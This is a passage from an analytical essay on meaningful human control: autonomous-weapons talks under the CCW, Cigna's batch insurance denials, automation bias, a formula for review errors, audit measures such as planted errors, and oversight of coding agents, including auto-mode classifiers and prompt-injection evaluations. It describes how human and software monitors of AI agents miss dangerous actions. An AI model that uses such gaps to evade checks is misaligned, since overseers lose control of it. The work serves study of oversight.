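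Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this contradicted the notion of autonomy, and Finland observed that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. An artillery shell reaches that point when it leaves the barrel. Norway answered that the Irish text did not demand constant control, only that the people responsible be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

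The United States proposed a middle option, in which measures could include monitoring the weapon and redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack "to the extent feasible". This would work for the loitering munition if it had a radio link. Without one, the commander could truthfully say that cancelling the attack was not feasible, but the reason would be that someone chose a munition that could not be recalled. A feasibility test protects civilians much better if it applies to the choice of weapon as well as to the minutes after launch.

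The American proposals were stronger than the draft in at least one respect. The draft referred to ensuring that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. The US delegate thought this too weak because the law requires people to limit the effects as necessary, not just to be able to. The delegation named three measures it considers always necessary: a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the expected effects (including civilian deaths), and steps to limit civilian harm.

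### Where governments and campaigners stand

US forces already work under a policy of this kind, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that operators can override. A weapon that engages only targets or specific target groups chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. This category closely resembles In den Bosch's exception for a specific group of targets.

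The directive requires that autonomous weapons undergo realistic testing and be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. A weapon should complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.

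Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The loitering munition would probably need the review, but the software that lists buildings would not, so the directive misses such software, as the CCW definition does. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, which is an internal policy, without a vote in Congress or the agreement of any other country.

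In Geneva, the United States has favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Russia goes further and sees no convincing argument for any new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This may be true if they recognise targets more accurately than frightened soldiers do. That would be a reason to test the weapons and publish the results, but Russia's position doesn't require anyone to do either.

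China called human control the core of the provision on the human role and was willing to restore the older wording, "human judgment and control". But it resisted most of the specific limits that would have made clear what the phrase requires. Türkiye accepts the text as a technical reference but opposes using it as a step toward a binding treaty.

After the September session, Austria said that the agreed elements should serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol, and that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. It also warned that separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. The differing interpretations of "control" already illustrate this risk.

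The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes rules that go beyond existing law, including a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because they would have to recognise when a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also warns that criminals and armed groups could acquire them.

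The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The radar hunter would comply with this restriction. Other objects become lawful targets through their use and can lose that status. In the paper's example, a weapon launched while a civilian bus is carrying soldiers could hit the bus after it has returned to its usual passengers. The restriction is easy to apply and addresses the delay between a decision and its effect, which is the main weakness of control exercised in advance.

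A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a stronger moral appeal but would restrict armies more, since they often fight people on foot. One argument for it is that a human should make certain grave decisions, however accurate machines become. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on 3 December, renewed the call for such a ban. Stop Killer Robots also wants these weapons prohibited.

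### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting in Geneva of all parties to the CCW. Support for a treaty had grown before the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the total membership. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser criterion than the one used in the earlier counts.

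Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the CCW committee, instead suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. At the end of October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold considers evidence of broad support for international controls.

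Under the consensus rule, these majorities could not force a decision. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November by giving the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law is enough. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

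Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters it was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The mandate moves the group from listing elements to drafting an instrument, and the drafters start with a definition that every party has accepted. But a government that objects to a binding protocol in 2026 could still object in 2028. States that want one could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

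### A supplier's conditions and a school in Minab

Anthropic sought contractual assurances from the US government that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

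The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

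In the dispute, Anthropic wanted a person to keep control over the use of force, while the government objected to a private company having a say in what a military system does. An elected government has a better claim than a company to set rules for its armed forces, and a general would have good reason to worry about a supplier who could alter a model during a war. But if a supplier's conditions fail, little else restricts the government's use of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 permits those that pass its reviews, and the CCW has produced no treaty on them.

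In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike, the most disputed of the year, hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. No weapon used in that strike is known to have chosen its own target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

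Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

If the officials are right about the intelligence, software may have passed on an old mistake, or it may have played no part in choosing the target. Outdated maps led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without any AI. If a person approved the strike, the system was outside the CCW definition, and none of the clauses that diplomats argued over in September would have applied. The campaign's pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is suggestive but does not show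 how long anyone spent looking at the school. Many teams may have worked in parallel, and some may have prepared their targets weeks earlier.

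## How to tell whether human control is real

An assurance that a human makes the final decision is little evidence of who controlled the result of a strike like the one in Minab. Courts and regulators face the same difficulty with refused loans and rejected insurance claims.

A person has real control over a decision if they could recognise a wrong output and change it. This generally requires:

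- information about the case that does not all come from the software
- enough time to examine it
- the competence to judge it
- the authority to change the result
- no penalty for using that authority.

Too little of any one of these can make the others ineffective. The last two are easy to confuse. For example, a manager can give every reviewer the right to overrule the software, then demand a written justification and a supervisor's signature for each disagreement, while agreement takes one click. Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort.

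*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that human overseers may also gradually become less able to catch a system's errors. It recommends that hospitals maintain their pathologists' skill in examining tissue, even where AI could handle the volume, because people who no longer do the work cannot check it.

### A review that took 1.2 seconds

The Cigna doctors who signed insurance denials in batches were qualified, and their signatures made the denials official. But former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. One said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time". At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

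The system was designed to save that time. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created it, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Cigna had previously paid many small claims because examining them cost more than paying them. For one nerve test, it estimated that it would automatically deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Its doctors received monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. The reporting does not show that Cigna punished slow reviewers, but a doctor who read every file would have looked very unproductive on the scorecard.

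Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. That makes a wrong rejection less harmful, but the patient still gets the bill. According to The Hospitalist, two members sued Cigna in California, alleging that it had not given claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require.

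One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified. A single case cannot show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and appeals would not show it either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

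### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define real control without relying on a person's position relative to the loop. They argue that someone can be in the loop and still lack the information or options to influence what matters. Their two necessary conditions for real control are tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting. Its behaviour would change if those reasons, or the facts behind them, changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that usually distinguished wolves from huskies correctly. It relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs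 rather than on the animals, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

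Neither condition requires a person to approve an action at the last moment. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink, and a commander can exercise control by setting limits before launch. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following existing military procedures is enough, because before each use a commander may have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and whether civilians might be present.

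In the Cigna case, tracking is hard to apply because the definition does not specify whose reasons count. The denials tracked the choices of the managers who had listed which tests to cover for which illnesses, but not the patient's medical needs, since a good reason in the file for doing the test would have made no difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave whose reasons count to the norms that apply in each setting, and accept that a system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. On this account, Cigna's executives may well have had meaningful control over the denials, but the doctors who signed them did not, even though insurance rules in many states rely on the doctors.

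The theory is most useful to a regulator as a source of tests. An inspector can change a fact that ought to matter, such as a diagnosis in the file, and see whether the decision changes. The inspector can also ask who can explain the system's limits and whether that person expects to be held responsible for its mistakes.

### Blame without control

A law that requires a human decision also provides somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. This person is a *moral crumple zone*, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

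Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

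Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. They had the authority to override the safety system but lacked the information to use that authority well. The people who had designed the control room or put off repairs attracted less attention than the operators did.

A similar pattern followed a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work. Yet Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers because they chose to introduce the system.

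The concept can excuse too much if it covers every operator. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 was supposed to watch the road, but police said she had been streaming a television programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. She had the means to brake, so her position differed from that of the Three Mile Island operators. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes before the crash, long enough for an operator to become complacent, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine. A civil jury can divide responsibility between the operator and the company, as the Florida jury did with Tesla, whereas a criminal charge against the operator alone does not.

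### What happens when people review AI advice

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably.

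One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. People may also miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining a machine's recommendations can make people trust the wrong ones more.

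People also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some overrides can be justified because a risk score predicts only some kinds of misconduct, and a judge may properly consider other things. But this does not explain the racial gap.

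The European Commission's research centre tested both tendencies in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, earning more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

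The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. Neither the warning nor the human review prevented this. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as aversion to algorithms, because participants often ignored the advice. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Advice can still change who gets the job when reviewers frequently disagree with it, because small effects on each choice add up. The experiment used small payments and simple tasks, so the effect's size may differ in a real personnel department. In interviews afterwards,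 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

People followed AI advice far more often in other hiring research. In a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They followed biased advice 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the AI without choosing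 anyone who looked worse on paper, which may explain part of the difference.

In medicine, researchers have planted errors in AI advice. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training about AI, assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a larger study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI.

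### When reviewers do catch errors

Green also cites a case where human review helped. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which ones to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could judge each score alongside other information about the family.

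Experience also helps people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, and even very experienced ones did so only 45.5% of the time.

Doctors may also copy AI less in real clinics than in laboratories. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. This doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes, because they may have ignored good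 advice as well as bad, as doctors sometimes do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well alone.

Research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they must decide before seeing it, but that they prefer and trust designs that don't require this. Employers may dislike the requirement too, since a recruiter who first judges a thousand applications alone saves no time.

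### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a machine makes yes/no decisions and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

error after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the new errors that the reviewer introduces.

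If a machine makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate (*p*) of 2%, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors (*d*) corrects 80 of them and misses 120. If the reviewer also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs (*f*), that adds 98 errors. The total is now 218, so review has raised the error rate from 2% to 2.18%. The same reviewer would have been very useful with a machine that made errors more often.

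| Machine's error rate | After the same review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.90% |
| 5% | 3.95% |
| 2% | 2.18% |
| 0.5% | 1.30% |
| 0.1% | 1.06% |

Review improves accuracy only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which here is about 2.4%. Even if the machine were almost perfect, the final error rate would stay near 1%, because this reviewer overturns 1% of correct decisions. If the machine erred once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who still caught 40% of the errors would improve accuracy only by overturning fewer than one in 2,500 correct decisions.

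The formula applies to the radiologists' results if *d* is the share of wrong suggestions they corrected and *f* is the share of correct suggestions after which they still gave a wrong rating. For the very experienced group, *d* was 45.5% and *f* was 17.7%. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions (30%) were wrong. At that rate, the very experienced group's review would have reduced the error rate only to about 29%. The inexperienced group, with a *d* of 19.8% and an *f* of 20.3%, would have raised it to about 38%. Mammogram ratings have several categories, so some of these errors may have been small disagreements.

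The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly stopping a disability pension may do much more harm than wrongly continuing one. In the example, the review is worthwhile if the errors it catches are on average at least 1.23 times as harmful as those it adds. A rule that requires a doctor to review only denials relies on such a difference in harm.

Another option is to send the reviewer only doubtful cases. Suppose the software can pick out 1,000 decisions that contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer would catch 48 of those errors and add about nine new ones, reducing the final error rate to 1.6%. But nobody would look at the other 9,000 decisions, so the law may treat them as solely automated. A rule that requires a person to review every decision can therefore make the decisions less accurate.

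A reviewer can also limit the harm when the machine breaks down. If a fault raised the machine's error rate to 30% for a day, this reviewer would prevent about 1,130 errors per 10,000 decisions. That would offset about two months of days on which review added 18 errors per 10,000. This assumes the reviewer is still alert after two months of seeing few errors, which the evidence on automation bias makes doubtful.

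Once a machine is accurate enough, keeping a person in ordinary decisions requires a reason other than accuracy. The person may be there to take responsibility for the decision, to give the applicant a hearing or to stop an unexpected failure. Each purpose calls for a different job. An official who hears appeals can give applicants human consideration without approving 10,000 files, and an engineer who watches for sudden changes in the refusal rate may notice a fault sooner than someone reading one case at a time.

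### What a regulator can measure

The *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to calculate from records. A rate of zero over many thousands of cases is suspicious. But Green criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automation, because it encourages overrides without making them correct. Three reviewers of the 10,000 decisions above could have very similar override rates:

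| Reviewer | Outputs changed | Errors caught | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| As in the example | 178 | 80 | 98 | 2.18% |
| Changes outputs at random | 178 | About 4 | About 174 | 3.7% |

A company that needs a respectable override rate can set its reviewers a quota, and they can meet it by changing decisions that hardly matter. Outcomes would help to distinguish useful overrides from harmful ones, but for many decisions nobody learns the outcome. For example, an employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

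*Seconds per case* is better at exposing nominal control than at proving real control. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though a short review is sometimes enough, for example to recognise a duplicate claim. But a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have simply left the file open, and a company can disable the approval button for the first two minutes. Averages can also mislead, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of instant ones. An inspector should ask for the full distribution of times and a log of which documents the reviewer opened. Companies may already keep some of this data to measure productivity, as Cigna's scorecards show.

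*Planted errors* come closest to measuring control directly. The regulator estimates *d* by putting outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's normal queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. It estimates *f* from outputs it knows to be right. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

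The test needs a fairly large sample. If a reviewer who catches 40% of errors faces 20 planted ones, the measured share could easily fall anywhere between about 20% and 60%. Estimating an *f* of 1% takes at least a thousand correct cases. The organisation must also remove the planted decisions before they affect a real patient or applicant. A company that designs its own test can choose obvious errors or warn its staff about the test, so the regulator should choose the cases and the date. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

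*Time to stop* matters for systems that act continuously. The useful measure runs from the first harmful action to the last, including the time people need to notice the problem and decide what to do. Suppose the online shop's agent begins paying false claims of €60 at six on a Friday evening, at a rate of 40 an hour. Its off-switch works instantly, but nobody checks on the agent until nine on Monday morning. By then it has paid 2,520 claims, worth €151,200.

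A company can make its stopping time look good by announcing a drill in advance and putting its best engineer at the console. Unannounced drills at night and on weekends are harder to prepare for. The slowest responses matter more than the median, as they do when drivers take over from an automated car. A fast response doesn't help if the operators misunderstand what they are stopping, as happened at Three Mile Island, where operators stopped an automatic system that was cooling the reactor.

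These measures work better together, because gaming one often worsens the result on another. A reviewer who overrides at random, for example, raises the override rate but also makes mistakes on the planted correct cases. None of the measures detects a penalty for overriding, so an inspector would also need to see how the organisation sets targets and pay, and what happened to the reviewers who disagreed most often.

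Green would put the burden of proof on the public agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to publish evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This would prevent agencies from adding a reviewer merely to make a poor algorithm acceptable. It could also keep out an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, if nobody has tested the officials. The agency could test them by having them decide the same planted cases without the algorithm.

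## AI agents whose level of control changes in use

A test of human oversight is only useful if the arrangement stays much the same afterwards. Reviewers in a benefits office will probably be doing the same job a month after an inspector tests them, but the user of an AI agent can change who approves its actions by pressing a key. Many AI laws assume that somebody can determine how much control people have over a system before anyone uses it. That assumption is often wrong for agents that do many kinds of work.

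### One agent in the course of a week

Suppose a programmer at a bus company uses a coding agent that can edit the code of the company's ticket website, run commands and change the live booking database. On Monday she gives it one small task at a time and approves every command. By Wednesday she is tired of the prompts, so she lets it run any Python program without asking. A Python program can do almost anything, including delete every booking, so this permission is broader than it sounds. On Friday evening she switches off approvals, gives the agent a list of forty bugs and goes home. The agent starts three more agents to share the work and a fourth to check it.

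In five days the agent moved from the bottom to the top of Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, although the model and the website stayed the same. The programmer was in the loop on Monday, but by Friday night nobody could step in. The company's records may still contain the original description, "a coding assistant with human approval", which is no longer accurate.

Real products offer this range of settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before changing a file or running a command, though users could bypass the checks. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced another option, in which software decides which actions can go ahead.

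### The model, the product, the deployment or the action

If the law classified the *model*, the bus company's agent would be in the same class as a tool that used the same model only to suggest the next line of code. Classifying the model suits duties that a developer can meet before release, such as testing how well the model can break into computer systems, but it would not take the booking database into account.

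The *product* is the model plus the software that gives it tools and asks for approvals. A regulator could classify it by its default setting, but then Friday's session might count as human-approved. If the regulator used the loosest setting instead, a student who approves every command in a homework project would be classified the same way as the bus company. Some rules still belong at the product level, because the maker chooses the default settings and decides whether users can turn off approvals.

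A *deployment* is the product with one company's permissions, data and staff. Classifying by deployment separates the bus company from the student, but it doesn't capture changes in control within the same deployment between Monday and Friday. One solution is to classify a deployment by the loosest setting that staff can select. To get into a lower class, the bus company would have to block the bypass setting or remove the agent's access to the live database, and either change would make its customers safer.

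Classifying each *action* is the most precise option. Reading an error log and deleting the booking table need very different amounts of control, even if the same agent does both within a minute. But actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy passengers' names into a test file and later upload that file to a public site. It is also unclear what counts as one action when a single approved program makes thousands of changes.

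It therefore seems best to decide which rules apply to each deployment, and to add requirements for the few actions that nobody can undo. The bus company could let its agent rewrite web pages overnight but require a person's approval and a fresh backup before the agent deletes bookings.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

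Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions they prevented. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

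The median unsupervised turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, but these turns then became somewhat shorter. Their length had risen smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to the increase, as well as the models' capability. By August, the engineering company Nuro was leaving research agents to work overnight.

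The agent itself provided some of the control by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This control depends on the model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty, so changing the model could weaken it even if the user's settings stayed the same.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which were probably the hardest to check. Claude classified the actions and often overestimated human involvement, so the true shares of actions involving people are probably lower.

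Anthropic also had Claude score actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A law based only on autonomy would treat sending the reminders more strictly than retrieving the records.

### When software gives the approval

Newer data suggests that approving each command gives people little control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Many users had approved whole programming languages, as the bus company's programmer did on Wednesday.

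Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. Some of these rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about safety. But if people think harder about a plan than about each of the many commands that follow, it is better to ask for their judgement when the plan is presented.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

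The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Also requiring human approval for every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands whose classification was uncertain.

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers were not protecting their own work. A programmer whose customers' bookings are at stake may be more careful, at least for the first few weeks. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

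Willison (2026), an independent programmer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Willison doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package presented as a routine part of running tests, and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

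Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August and began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in October. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A person can therefore leave the loop and return to it without changing a setting.

A law that required human approval of every action would have mandated the weaker safeguard in this experiment. It would also slow work, because human review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). But a classifier cannot be held responsible for a mistake as a person can, and one from the same company as the agent may miss the same mistakes the agent does. A legislator could instead require any approver, human or software, to catch a minimum share of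 planted errors, and require that a named person be responsible for the result. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### Separate ratings for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1 to C5 and permission, or allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
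|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide results when somebody calls on it | Carry out single tasks on request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Recommend, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, reversal or another way to limit harm |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
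| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt as it changes | Make decisions within set policies, without human intervention |

The main example is an agent at ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A reviewer first rates the agent's capability. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the agent locates a gap, examines logs to find the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. It is rated C4 because it turns a general goal into several coordinated steps. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

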